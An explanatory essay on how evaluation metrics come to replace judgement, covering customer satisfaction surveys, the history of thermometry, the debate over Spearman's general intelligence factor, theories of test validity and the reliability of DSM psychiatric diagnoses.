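# Reification of evaluation metrics: when measures come to replace judgement

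## What it means for a measure to replace judgement

An evaluation metric is a number, grade or checklist that people use to say how good something is, such as a pupil's essay, a surgeon's preparation or a computer program. People reify a metric when they treat it as if it were the quality it stands for. To reify, from the Latin *res* (thing), is to make a thing out of what is not one. Critics in education, psychology and medicine have long complained about this, and people have recently begun to make the same complaint about the evaluation of AI systems.

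The customer satisfaction score is an ordinary example. To find out whether customers were satisfied, a manager might once have visited the shops, read the letters, talked to the staff and come to a view. Many companies now run a survey instead. Every year, the American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI) interviews about 250 recent customers of each of the largest consumer companies in the United States. In three of its questions, customers rate on a scale from 1 to 10 how satisfied they are overall, how far the company fell short of or exceeded their expectations, and how close it comes to an ideal they imagine. The index is a weighted average of the three answers, and the weights are nearly equal in the data for *Do Managers Know What Their Customers Think and Why?* (Hult, Morgeson and colleagues, 2017), which cover 97 firms. The result is a number such as 7.8, which people in meetings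 soon call "customer satisfaction".

Satisfaction itself, whatever it consists of, is the *construct*, the quality the evaluation is meant to be about. The survey and the number it yields are the *measure*. The customers' answers are a *proxy*, something easier to observe, which the company uses because it believes that answers and satisfaction go together. Complaints and repeat purchases are other proxies for the same construct. The choice of proxy affects the result. Customers of the 97 firms gave an average of 8.35 when asked how satisfied they were overall, but the same customers gave the same firms an average of 7.46 when asked to compare the firm with their ideal.

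*Reliability* is how far a measure gives the same result when someone repeats it or another person applies it. If a branch surveys only a dozen customers a month, its score will fluctuate even when nothing in the branch changes. *Validity* is how far a measure supports the conclusions people draw from it. A survey can be reliable without being valid. If it reaches only contented customers, for example, it will give the same high score every month. Bandalos (2018) acknowledges in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences* that theorists do not agree on an exact definition of validity. She adopts the one in the American testing profession's *Standards*, which is the degree to which "evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for a proposed use. On that definition, a score can be valid only for a particular use.

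Even a valid score has to be interpreted with judgement. If eight customers answer 10 and two answer 1, the average is 8.2, the same as if eight answer 8 and two answer 9. More arithmetic cannot settle whether a firm that delights eight people and infuriates two is doing as well as one that pleases all ten. The French jurist Alain Supiot, quoted by the Centre for Free Expression (2018), holds that evaluation differs from measurement because it relates the measurement to a value judgement, which gives the measurement its meaning. An *overall judgement* is a single verdict that a competent person gives on the whole without adding up separate items, as the manager who toured the shops did.

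### Reification and its signs

Alfred North Whitehead (1925) gave the error its best-known name in *Science and the modern world*. Seventeenth-century physicists had described nature as bits of matter, each at a definite place at a definite instant. Whitehead thought this was a brilliant abstraction but a poor account of what is most concrete in nature. He called the error of "mistaking the abstract for the concrete" the "Fallacy of Misplaced Concreteness". He was writing about matter, but his diagnosis and remedy also apply to scores. Abstractions let people reason clearly about a few definite things, and well-chosen ones lead to important truths, but they all leave something out. Since nobody can think without abstractions, Whitehead recommended revising them vigilantly rather than giving them up.

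John Stuart Mill had traced a similar error to language half a century earlier. He remarked that people are strongly inclined to believe that whatever has a name must be a thing that exists independently. When they can't find such a thing, they suppose that it must be peculiarly mysterious rather than conclude that it doesn't exist.

Reification is an error of belief or inference, so it is hard to observe. A manager who says "satisfaction is up" may be confusing the measure with satisfaction itself or just using shorthand. Three signs help distinguish the two.

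People start to call the score by the name of the construct it was meant to measure. Michael Harris and Bill Tayler, in an article that the NZ Herald reprinted, describe a company that adopts "delighting the customer" as its strategy and tracks its progress with survey scores. Employees come to think that the strategy is to maximise the scores. Management researchers call this surrogation. The shared name alone is weak evidence that the measure has replaced judgement, because everybody abbreviates, but it still does some harm. Once "satisfaction" means the score, people have lost the word they need to ask whether satisfaction rose or only the score did.

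A measure has replaced judgement when people side with the score against an overall judgement and do not look into the disagreement. For example, a shop manager might report that customers are leaving angry, and head office might reply that satisfaction stands at 8.2. Head office may well be right, since the manager may have seen three bad afternoons, but it is reifying the score if nobody tries to find out. The car-hire company Enterprise offers a contrast. Its index is the percentage of customers who tick the top box, "completely satisfied", so a customer who ticks the next box down counts the same as a furious one. According to Harvard Business Review's *The dangers of linking pay to customer feedback*, branches with low scores attacked the measure, the questionnaire and the sampling in the index's early days. Some of these criticisms were presumably self-serving, but the company went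 on to refine its methods, and its employees came to trust the index as a fair indicator.

People use the score for new purposes and drop its original caveats. The ACSI exists to compare companies and industries. Its 250 interviews provide some information about a national chain, almost none about one branch, and none about one clerk. Yet companies often use satisfaction surveys to rate individual staff, a practice that MarTech's *Are your CX metrics hurting your customer experience?* criticises. An employee can then get a poor score because a customer dislikes a company policy the employee cannot change. A professional testing standard, reproduced in the California State Personnel Board's manual on selecting staff, requires anyone who uses a test in a way that nobody has validated to justify the new use, with new evidence if necessary.

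Writers at Bain & Company, the consultancy that promotes the Net Promoter Score, a rival satisfaction measure, disagree about such an extension. One objects on a company page that making the score a bonus objective for frontline teams runs against its spirit. Rob Markey, a colleague, argues in the Harvard Business Review piece that most companies should eventually tie employees' pay to customer feedback, even for customer-facing staff, but only after meeting certain conditions. Both accept that this use of the score has to be justified, and it is the assumption that no justification is needed that marks reification.

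### Gaming, and honest reliance

Gaming a measure means raising the score in ways that do not improve the construct. Two so-called laws describe it. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is not Goodhart's own wording, but it appears in Simplesat's *When customer satisfaction metrics backfire* (2024) and many other places. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the same decade that the more people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the more they will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. Both laws describe the effects of using a measure for control or decisions, and both can hold even if nobody mistakes the measure for the construct.

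Indeed the people who game a score are often the ones who see the difference most clearly. Several car makers, by the account of another Bain & Company page, telephoned every customer two weeks after the purchase to ask whether all was well. The firm that made the calls had no means of fixing anything. The purpose was to prime customers for a later call from J.D. Power, whose surveys rank car makers by satisfaction. At Enterprise, rumour had it that some branches altered a digit or two in the telephone numbers of unhappy customers, so that the surveyors could not reach them. An employee who does this knows perfectly well that the customer is unhappy. That is gaming without reification, at least in the branch. (If head office then reads the improved score as improved service, the reification happens there.)

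Reification can also occur without gaming, even when no one's pay depends on the score and staff never see it. Hult and colleagues note that dissatisfied customers have two basic options, complaining or leaving. The ACSI interviews recent buyers, so customers who left some time ago drop out of its sample. Suppose a firm has a hundred customers, of whom ninety would answer 8 and ten would answer 2. The average is 7.4. If the ten leave, the average rises to 8.0. The new score is accurate for the people surveyed, but no customer is happier than before, so a board that announces an improvement in customer satisfaction has confused the score with the construct.

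A manager can rely honestly on a good proxy without doing either of these things. Suppose a manager reads the satisfaction score every month, seldom visits a shop, and can say why. Across the 97 firms, the satisfaction index correlated at 0.80 with customers' stated intention to buy again and at −0.73 with the rate of complaints. Those are respectable grounds for relying on the score, though the figures all come from the same interviews, and customers who intend to buy again may not do so. If sales fell while the score rose, this manager would go and look. The manager might still be wrong about the proxy, but would not have forgotten that it is one. The historian Jerry Muller, a prominent critic of metrics, allows for such cases. He attributes the problem to excessive and inappropriate measurement, "not metrics, but metric fixation", in a passage that MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don’t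 Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* quotes in order to answer him.

### Why institutions prefer scores

*Trust in Numbers* (1995), by the historian Theodore Porter, offers an influential explanation of why institutions so readily give up judgement if it can do what a score cannot. A review of the book on the blog Surfing Complexity (2024) contrasts judgement calls, which are subjective and largely implicit, with explicit calculation, such as working out the return on an investment before approving a project. Porter argues that experts turn to calculation under pressure from outside, and do so most where they are weak, private negotiation looks suspect and trust is scarce. He thinks the usual view of calculation, as rigorous and the mark of a mature field, gets this history wrong.

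Numbers are easy to send. A head office five hundred miles away can compare one shop's 7.8 with the 7.4 of a shop in another town, but it can't share the manager's feel for the shop. Christianity Today's *Why We Trust Numbers More Than People* (1997), discussing Porter, explains that standardisation overcomes geography by relieving knowledge of "the burden of on-site judgment". Trust in impersonal procedures replaces trust in local know-how.

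Numbers also look impartial. Porter writes that a decision made by the numbers "has at least the appearance of being fair and impersonal". Somebody still chose the three questions and who would answer them, but they did so earlier and out of sight, so the person who applies the result today seems not to be choosing at all.

Relying on a measure protects officials. Porter holds that numbers appeal most strongly to bureaucrats who can claim neither popular election nor divine right. An official who closes a branch because its score fell below 7 can point to the rule, whereas one who closes it after a visit has to defend the visit and perhaps his motives. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes how battles within the American federal bureaucracy led to ever more elaborate methods of cost-benefit analysis, with standardised routines to guard their objectivity.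 It also remarks that practitioners know among themselves the errors and pitfalls in their figures, while their discipline presents itself to the public as perfectly objective. Caveats can easily get lost because the people who act on a number are not the ones who produced it and know its flaws.

Twenty-five years after his book, Porter found in *Our touching faith in numbers* that people still preferred calculation to human wisdom, even where the data were unreliable. His history explains why institutions adopt scores, but it doesn't show that scores are worse than the judgement they replaced. An official who has to show his calculations because no one trusts him may make better decisions than a powerful man who never has to justify his.

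### What judgement costs

Judgement is inconsistent. Two managers can visit the same shop and reach opposite verdicts, and so can one manager who visits twice. Judgement can also be biased by friendship, prejudice or hope. It is expensive because competent people are scarce and have to spend time on each case. It is also hard to check. If a manager can say only that she has seen many shops, an outsider can't tell whether she judges well or just has a fixed opinion.

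Hult and colleagues measured one of these drawbacks by asking marketing and sales managers to answer the ACSI questions as they believed their customers would. They kept only managers who rated their knowledge of their customers at 8 or more out of 10. These managers' estimates of satisfaction averaged 8.08, while the customers' own answers averaged 7.77. The managers believed that 9.4 per cent of customers had complained in the past six months, when 13.5 per cent had. They also thought complaints were much less closely tied to dissatisfaction than the customers' answers showed. Their estimates varied more from firm to firm than the customers' scores did, partly because the study had about eleven managers per firm and some 250 customers.

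The managers erred in their own favour, but not by much. They were almost exactly right about the quality of their products, at 8.28 against 8.30. The paper also reports that satisfaction is significantly lower in firms whose managers misread their customers more. That claim rests on a comparison of the fifteen best-aligned firms with the fifteen worst (7.89 against 7.43), and the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). Two of its five authors held posts at the ACSI's own company and at a related consultancy, so they had some interest in showing that managers need surveys. The managers' task was to predict survey answers, which necessarily made the survey the standard of correctness. The study can therefore show that managers misjudge what customers will tell an interviewer. If a manager and the survey disagree about how satisfied customers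 really are, other evidence is needed to settle which is right, such as what the customers went on to do.

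## Temperature and intelligence: when a score may be treated as a quantity

When a nurse reads 39 from a thermometer and says that the patient's temperature is 39, nobody accuses her of confusing a measure with a construct. She trusts the reading over a hand on the forehead and would use the same scale for a bath or an oven. These habits would be suspect in a manager with a satisfaction score, but they are harmless in the nurse because physicists spent well over a century justifying them. In the eighteenth century, physicists had little to check a thermometer against except other thermometers and their own skin, whereas a company can check its satisfaction survey against whether customers come back. Psychologists have been trying since 1904 to justify treating intelligence scores as we now treat temperature readings, and people still dispute whether they have succeeded.

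### The thermometer circle

The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang reconstructs the physicists' work in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). They first needed fixed points at which to mark the scale, and boiling water proved awkward. When the Royal Society appointed a committee on the matter in 1776, the boiling points marked on even the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit, as Granados Mateo (2026) recounts in *How scientists made temperature measurable*. Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, shook a flask of water almost without pause for four weeks to drive out the dissolved air. The water reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively. In Chang's view, scientists had to manufacture a dependable fixed point, which they eventually got from steam at a standard pressure in a suitable vessel.

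The scale between the fixed points was a harder problem. Suppose an instrument maker fills three thermometers with mercury, alcohol and water, marks 0 at melting ice and 100 at steam on each, and divides the tube between the marks into a hundred equal parts. The three will agree only at 0 and 100. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes, gives figures from Chang's book in which the alcohol thermometer reads 44 and the water thermometer 26 when the mercury reads 50. Equal divisions are right only if the fluid expands by the same amount for every degree. To find out whether mercury does, one would have to compare its volume with its temperature, which requires a thermometer already known to be correct.

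Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, from the Greek for law. A scientist infers a quantity X, which nobody can observe directly, from something observable, Y. The inference needs a law that gives X for each value of Y, but nobody can test that law without values of X from some other source.

De Luc tried to get those values by mixing. Equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points should settle halfway between them. On his scale, where water boiled at 80, he prepared a mixture that should have stood at 40. A mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol thermometer 33.7 and a water thermometer 19.2. De Luc concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming. The chemist John Dalton disagreed, and saw little use in mixing water until someone had settled the point,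 which would itself require a thermometer.

In the 1840s the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault gave up trying to prove which thermometer was right. He set a weaker requirement that he could test without any theory of heat. If a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, then all thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another. Regnault called such instruments comparable. To test for comparability, he varied something about the instrument that ought to make no difference. With mercury thermometers he varied the glass, and got these readings in degrees Celsius:

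| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal from Choisy-le-Roi | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

The mercury thermometers agree at 100, which is a fixed point, and differ by 6.5 degrees in the last row. Regnault varied the density of the air in his air thermometers, and two of them stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C. Not every gas was suitable, since at about 320°C a thermometer filled with sulphuric acid gas read almost 3 degrees lower than one filled with air.

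Comparability is a form of reliability. A type of thermometer that lacks it cannot be right, assuming that a body has only one temperature at a time. Chang calls this assumption the principle of single value and says that neither logic nor experience can justify it. But a type can be comparable and still be wrong. If alcohol thermometers had agreed among themselves while differing from air thermometers, Regnault could not have used his test to choose between them. He also had to use mercury thermometers, which he had just discredited, to find the temperature of the air in the thin tubes of his apparatus, though there was so little air in the tubes that the error hardly mattered. At some point, as Granados Mateo puts it, judgement was unavoidable, and Regnault had to decide that the agreement was good enough to work with.

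Around 1850, William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to define an absolute temperature that did not depend on any particular fluid. He and James Joule then established that Regnault's air thermometers agreed in practice with the new scale, as a later physics paper, *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, records. Barwich and Chang (2015), in *Sensory Measurements*, describe the whole sequence as "epistemic iteration". Researchers provisionally trusted mercury thermometers, used them to learn about gases, used gas thermometers to correct the mercury ones, and finally used the theory to correct the gas thermometers. Each step was uncertain but could reveal errors in the one before.

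Physicists can now say which thermometers err, by how much and why, and at what point each stops working. A proxy needs roughly this kind of support before it can be trusted as a measure. Even then, people can misinterpret the number. An object at 60°C is not twice as hot as one at 30°C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out. Anyone who thinks it is twice as hot has reified the numerals, even though temperature itself is real.

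### Bridgman's way out

In 1927, the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman proposed a view on which the circle never arises. He had produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him. Every known gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had reason to wonder what his figures meant. He concluded that a concept is nothing more than the operations by which people measure it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) opens with his statement that "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". On this view, length measured by ruler and length measured by light signal are strictly two concepts. Physicists may use one name for both only because the results agree where both methods work.

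On this view, the readings of Regnault's two mercury thermometers do not conflict, because one measures mercury-in-crystal temperature and the other measures mercury-in-ordinary-glass temperature. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that science would end up with an endless supply of temperatures and lengths, which would obscure the simple laws that connect them. Operationalism also leaves no room to ask whether a measure is a good one, the question an evaluator most needs to ask, because a procedure that defines a concept is automatically a valid measure of it.

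Operationalism changed psychology much more than it changed physics. Edwin Boring, one of the psychologists who supported it, had already written in 1923 that "intelligence is simply what the tests of intelligence test" (quoted in Zhao 2023, *Measuring the Nonexistent*). Taken strictly, this means an intelligence score can't be reified, because there is nothing beyond the score to confuse it with. But if a school puts a child in a slower class because of the score, and the parents ask why those puzzles should matter, the school can't reply that the child lacks intelligence. That would only repeat that the child did badly on the puzzles.

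Bridgman later admitted that his definition went too far. He also worried about something close to reification. He warned that "our verbal machinery has no built-in cutoff", so people go on using a word after the procedure that gave it meaning has stopped working. Later psychologists mostly kept operational definitions as provisional tools. Edward Tolman, for example, used the time since a rat's last meal to control for its hunger, but never denied that hunger was a feeling. An ill rat may go a day without food and not be hungry, which a researcher can say only if "hunger" means more than the number of hours since the rat last ate.

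### Spearman's general factor and Gould's charge

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman published data on how well children judged pitch, brightness and weight. Children who judged one of these accurately tended to judge the others accurately, and their abilities in apparently unrelated school subjects were also correlated. Spearman inferred that all intellectual activity shares "one fundamental function (or groups of functions)", as quoted in *Bifactor Models for Predicting Criteria by General and Specific Factors*. The words in brackets made his claim more cautious than those of many of his followers. He called the common element the general factor, or *g*, and supposed that a score on any test depends partly on *g* and partly on something specific to that test. According to *Specific Abilities in the Workplace*, he sometimes equated *g* with "mental energy".

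In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the biologist Stephen Jay Gould accused Spearman and his successors of reifying *g*. He accepted that test scores correlate, but objected to treating a mathematical summary of the correlations as a thing in the head that each person has a certain amount of. Correlations alone do not reveal a cause. For example, Gould's own age, the population of Mexico and the price of Swiss cheese had all risen together for years. He also pointed out that the American psychologist Louis Thurstone had accounted for the same kind of test data with several separate abilities and no dominant one, and that the mathematics could not show which description was true.

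A small example shows how little the summary adds. Take four tests, each scaled so that its scores have a variance of 1, and suppose that every pair correlates at 0.5. The total variance is 4. Principal component analysis, a close relative of Spearman's method, looks for the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much of this variance as possible. Since all four tests are alike here, the best weights are equal. The variance that the sum captures, its eigenvalue, is each test's correlation with itself plus its correlations with the other three:

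1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5

Dividing by the total of 4 gives 62.5%, so one dimension accounts for well over half of all the differences in scores. That percentage follows entirely from the correlation of 0.5 between the tests. If the tests correlated at 0.2, the same calculation would give 1.6, or 40%, and if they did not correlate at all it would give 1, or 25%. Any set of tests that all correlate positively will yield a first component on which every test counts in the same direction. The size of that component restates how strongly the tests correlate on average, so it cannot count as further evidence that they have a common cause.

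Spearman's model does supply a cause. If *g* accounts for half the variance of each test, and the rest is specific to the test, then each test correlates with *g* at about 0.71, and any two tests correlate with each other at 0.71 × 0.71, or 0.5. The component captures 62.5% of the variance and *g* only 50% because the component also includes some of the variance specific to each test. Spearman's model fits perfectly, but a very different model fits just as well.

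### Thomson's alternative

The educational psychologist Godfrey Thomson realised by 1914 that the data did not require Spearman's interpretation (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009, *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*). Thomson proposed that the mind contains a great many small elements, or "bonds", and that each test draws on a sample of them.

Suppose there are 1,000 of these small abilities, all independent, so that being good at one gives no hint about any other. Each test draws on a random 500, and the score is their sum. If each ability contributes a variance of 1, the score has a variance of 500. About half of the 500 abilities in one test, or 250, will also turn up in any other test. Only these shared abilities make the two scores rise and fall together, so the covariance is 250, and the correlation is

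250 ÷ 500 = 0.5

The overlap will vary by chance, but with 1,000 abilities nearly all the correlations will fall between 0.45 and 0.55. The same calculation would give a first component explaining about 62.5% of the variance, and an analyst might well call it general intelligence. Yet nothing in the model corresponds to *g*. About sixty of the abilities will enter all four tests, but they don't produce the pattern, because with ten tests only about one ability would enter them all and the correlations would still be near 0.5. Tests that draw on a larger share of the abilities correlate more highly, just as tests that depend more on *g* do in Spearman's model.

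Defenders of *g* have several replies. Tredoux (2025) argues in *A Gaggle of g's* that Thomson's model is only an illustration. Thomson himself denied that it described how the mind physically operates, and in Tredoux's view it restates Spearman's theory from a different starting point. This objection has some force, since nobody has ever listed the bonds. In *g, a statistical myth*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, a participant similarly asked critics for a credible account of how thought works that fits the data reasonably well without any mechanism resembling *g*. The psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues had offered a candidate in 2006. In their model, separate abilities become correlated because they help one another grow during childhood. For example, a child who reads better also learns more words.

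Thomson's illustration is still enough to refute Spearman's inference from the correlations to a common cause, because it showed that the correlations could exist without one. *Measuring mental capacity*, a later paper on fitting Thomson's model to test scores, concludes that Spearman's and Thomson's models are statistically indistinguishable but "offer radically different interpretations of how the brain works".

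The defenders' most practical argument is that *g* predicts outcomes in life. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, it typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in intelligence tests, and it predicts school achievement, job performance, income and how long people live. This evidence shows that the scores mean something, but it doesn't show which model is right, because a person who had more of Thomson's small abilities would also tend to do better at school and at work. In about 2000, researchers agreed that specific abilities added little to what *g* predicts, but *Bifactor Models for Predicting Criteria by General and Specific Factors* reports that this consensus has since shifted.

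*The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI*, a paper on emotional intelligence, calls the existence of *g* "largely undisputed", citing factor analysis and genetic research. That is right if *g* means the pattern of correlations, but factor analysis can't establish that a single cause produces the pattern, for the reason Thomson gave. Genetic findings would help if they led to a mechanism. Showing that scores run in families would not be enough, since people could inherit many small abilities as easily as one large one.

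A defender could also borrow Regnault's test and ask whether different sets of tests agree. If two batteries of ten tests each have correlations of 0.5 throughout, their total scores will correlate at 50 ÷ 55, or 0.91. That is respectable comparability, so the choice of tests matters less than critics sometimes suppose. But the calculation uses only the correlations, so the result is the same under Thomson's model. Regnault's test could not prove that air thermometers were right either. Thermodynamics supplied much of the remaining justification, and the study of intelligence has no equivalent theory.

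Even if *g* exists, it may not be a quantity. Thermoscopes, which preceded thermometers, could show that one body was hotter than another but not by how much. *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* uses the history of the two instruments to examine whether mental attributes can be quantified or only ranked. Test publishers fit IQ scores to a bell curve with an average of 100, so a score mainly records where a person stands relative to others. This procedure does not ensure that the difference between 100 and 110 is the same amount of intelligence as the difference between 130 and 140. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Joel Michell accuses his profession of never seriously testing whether the attributes it studies have the structure of quantities. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh reply that modern statistical models of test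 answers do test this assumption indirectly, because the data may not fit the models.

Barwich and Chang accept assembling *g* from tests that agree well enough with one another, which is how pyrometers and other physical standards began. They object to identifying it as "the" measure of intelligence. Gould's charge is fair against anyone who treats *g* as an established single cause, but much weaker against a psychologist who uses it as a predictive summary.

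### What makes a test valid

Whether an unproved cause matters depends on what validity requires, and theorists of testing have given at least half a dozen answers.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it with other constructs and, ultimately, with things people can observe. Researchers validate a test by confirming this network. Temperature has about as good a network as a construct can have, since it connects the expansion of gases with the efficiency of engines and the melting of ice. The network for intelligence includes many correlations, with school marks, income and so on, but few laws that explain them. Cronbach came to see this as a general weakness, and in 1980, as Zhao relates, he complained that the usual validation report had become "an unordered array of correlations" with no coordinated argument.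 On the Cronbach and Meehl account, people may come to treat a construct as real as its network grows and survives testing, but they reify it if they treat it as real when they have only correlations.

Samuel Messick (1989) widened validity to include what people do with the results, defining it as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions based on a score. He also named two ways in which a test can fail. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out part of what it should cover, and construct-irrelevant variance means that something else affects the score. Regnault's glass is a physical example of irrelevant variance, since the reading depended on the vessel as well as the heat. A mercury thermometer in an Arctic winter is an example of underrepresentation, because mercury freezes near −40°C and the thermometer registers nothing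 colder. Intelligence tests are open to both faults. A test of short puzzles with one right answer leaves out the ability to plan a week's work. *Valid for What?* (Larroulet Philippi, 2020) cites studies in which pupils' test scores varied with the calories in their lunch, the air pollution and the temperature on the day.

Someone who reifies the score, believing that it is intelligence, can't suspect the test of either of Messick's two faults, which are leaving out part of intelligence and measuring something irrelevant to it.

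Michael Kane asks testers to make an argument that states how a score will be interpreted and used, sets out the steps from the score to that interpretation and use, and gives evidence for each step. The American testing *Standards*, which tie validity to a proposed use, adopted this approach in 2014. A doctor who reads 39°C on a thermometer needs evidence that the instrument is accurate near body temperature and that such a reading indicates fever, but doesn't need a theory of heat. Similarly, a school can use an intelligence test to predict marks if the scores predict marks there, regardless of whether Spearman or Thomson was right.

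Each new use then needs a new argument. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer that used intelligence tests to select people for higher-level jobs, because tests should evaluate people for the job and not in the abstract. A benchmark that ranks AI models on programming tasks would likewise need a further argument before anyone used it to decide whose code to accept. An existing use can also lose its justification. The education researcher Lorrie Shepard describes students who take science courses instead of humanities to raise their marks on the American medical school entrance test. If enough students do this, the test may stop identifying those who will do well. On Kane's account, it would then be less valid, even though its questions have not changed. Reification, on this account, means using a score for a new purpose as if the original justification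 still applied.

Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden (2004) argued that validity is simpler than theorists had made it. They held that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores, regardless of what anyone knows about this or does with the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid by this standard because temperature exists and makes the mercury expand. Intelligence tests are valid measures of *g* if Spearman is right about it. If Thomson is right, there is no *g* to cause the scores, so the tests are invalid as measures of it however well they predict, though they might still be valid for something else, such as how many of the small abilities a person has. On this account, treating *g* as real is making a factual claim, which the evidence may or may not support.

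Larroulet Philippi argues that the definition leaves open how strong the causal link has to be. If scores must reflect all differences in the attribute and nothing else, no intelligence test is valid, because a test with a limited number of questions misses small differences, and motivation and mood affect the result. If any causal influence is enough, even a survey of holidays would be a valid intelligence test, because intelligence probably has some effect on income, and income affects how often people go on holiday.

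Larroulet Philippi also argues that no one can fix a sensible level in between for all purposes. For example, one medical test might catch every case of a disease but raise some false alarms, while another might raise no false alarms but miss some cases. A doctor should use the first to rule the disease out and the second to confirm that a patient has it. It makes no sense to ask which test is more valid until somebody says what it is for. So even someone who accepts that validity rests on causes has to consider purpose, as Kane and Messick wanted.

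Zhao disputes the realist inference that made *g* persuasive, that a test could hardly predict so well unless the thing it measures existed. Two defenders of the five-factor theory of personality wrote that it would otherwise be hard to see how "cognitive fictions can explain real-life outcomes". Zhao answers that testers usually call a test valid because it does its job, which it can do even if no such thing exists. A firm may use a satisfaction survey to choose between two ways of serving customers, and if profits rise as promised, the survey has worked. That success does not show that each customer has a definite amount of satisfaction. People can also change the world to fit a measure. German foresters devised standard methods for calculating the yield of timber, then planted forests that were easier to count. The accuracy of their figures for the new forests was no evidence that they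 had described the old ones well.

Zhao would therefore reverse the usual order. Researchers should first establish that particular tests work for particular purposes, then look for a theory that explains why several of them work. They should not claim that the construct exists unless the theory proves powerful enough to justify the claim. The history of temperature fits this order quite well, since thermometers were useful long before anyone could say what they measured. There are plenty of useful intelligence tests and at least three theories of why they correlate, but researchers have not yet found the evidence to choose among the theories.

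For a strict operationalist, reification is not a possible mistake, because there is no attribute behind the score. For Borsboom and his colleagues, it is a mistake only if the attribute does not exist or does not cause the score. Cronbach and Meehl, and Zhao on stricter terms, hold that people can justify speaking of a real quantity, as physicists did with temperature and as psychologists have so far done only in part with *g*. Messick, Kane and Larroulet Philippi point out that even when the quantity is undoubtedly real, it is an error to assume that a measure good for one purpose is good for any other. An oven thermometer measures a real temperature but is useless for checking whether a child has a fever.

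## Psychiatric diagnosis: lists of symptoms taken for diseases

No blood test or brain scan can confirm that a patient has depression or schizophrenia, so psychiatrists diagnose both from what patients say and do. Since 1980 most have worked from lists of criteria in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which the American Psychiatric Association publishes. The psychiatrists who drew up the lists faced a problem much like Regnault's, because psychiatrists disagreed in their diagnoses just as his mercury thermometers gave different readings when the glass differed.

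The second edition, DSM-II (1968), gave a short description of each disorder and left the rest to the clinician. Depressive neurosis, for example, was "an excessive reaction of depression" to an inner conflict or to a loss. In *Towards a genuinely medical model for psychiatric nosology* (2012), Nesse and Stein ask whether depression over the loss of a favourite cat is excessive, a question on which psychiatrists would disagree. Diagnosis also varied between countries. According to Hyman's *The Diagnosis of Mental Disorders* (2010), schizophrenia appeared to be twice as common in the United States as in Britain in the 1970s because doctors diagnosed it differently. The difference mattered to patients once doctors had lithium, which helps people with bipolar disorder but not people with schizophrenia.

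The third edition, DSM-III (1980), dropped psychoanalytic theory and replaced the descriptions with explicit criteria. A patient had major depression if at least five of nine symptoms had lasted two weeks, and schizophrenia only if the illness had at some point lasted six months continuously. Two doctors can agree more easily on whether six months have passed than on whether an illness is "chronic". Choosing the thresholds still took judgement, but a committee now exercised it once for everybody. As Hyman points out, there was no evidence for choosing six months, and the World Health Organization's manual requires only one. The five-symptom threshold had no firmer basis. Robert Spitzer, who led the work on DSM-III, said that "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much", which the psychiatrist Awais Aftab quotes in Psychiatry at the Margins' *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the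 DSM* (2026).

### How far psychiatrists came to agree

Researchers usually express agreement between two raters as kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Before publishing DSM-5 in 2013, the American Psychiatric Association ran field trials in which two clinicians separately interviewed the same patient, up to two weeks apart. Darrel Regier and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder, 0.56 for bipolar I disorder, 0.46 for schizophrenia, 0.28 for major depression and 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder. *Personality disorder coverage, prevalence, and convergence* records that the scale used in the trials counts 0.72 as "very good". *Identifying transdiagnostic neurobiomarkers for precision major psychiatric disorders via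 machine learning* puts the figures for major depression and generalised anxiety disorder in the "questionable and unacceptable ranges".

Suppose two clinicians each diagnose major depression in 30 of the same 100 patients. By chance alone, they would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 58% of the patients. A kappa of 0.28 means they agree on 0.58 + 0.28 × 0.42, or about 70%. They disagree about the other 30 patients, so the second clinician diagnoses depression in only about 15 of the 30 people whom the first considers depressed.

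Trials of earlier editions had produced higher figures, but they used methods that made agreement easier, and the association expected a drop. The clinicians in the new trials also interviewed patients much as they normally would. Raters who follow a set interview can do much better with the same criteria. *Validity and reliability of the kiddie schedule for affective disorders and schizophrenia* tested a Spanish version of one such interview for children and reported a kappa of 0.77 for major depression and 0.92 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), but only 0.39 for post-traumatic stress disorder, based on seven cases. This suggests that much of the disagreement arises before clinicians record any symptoms, when they decide what to ask and whether an answer counts.

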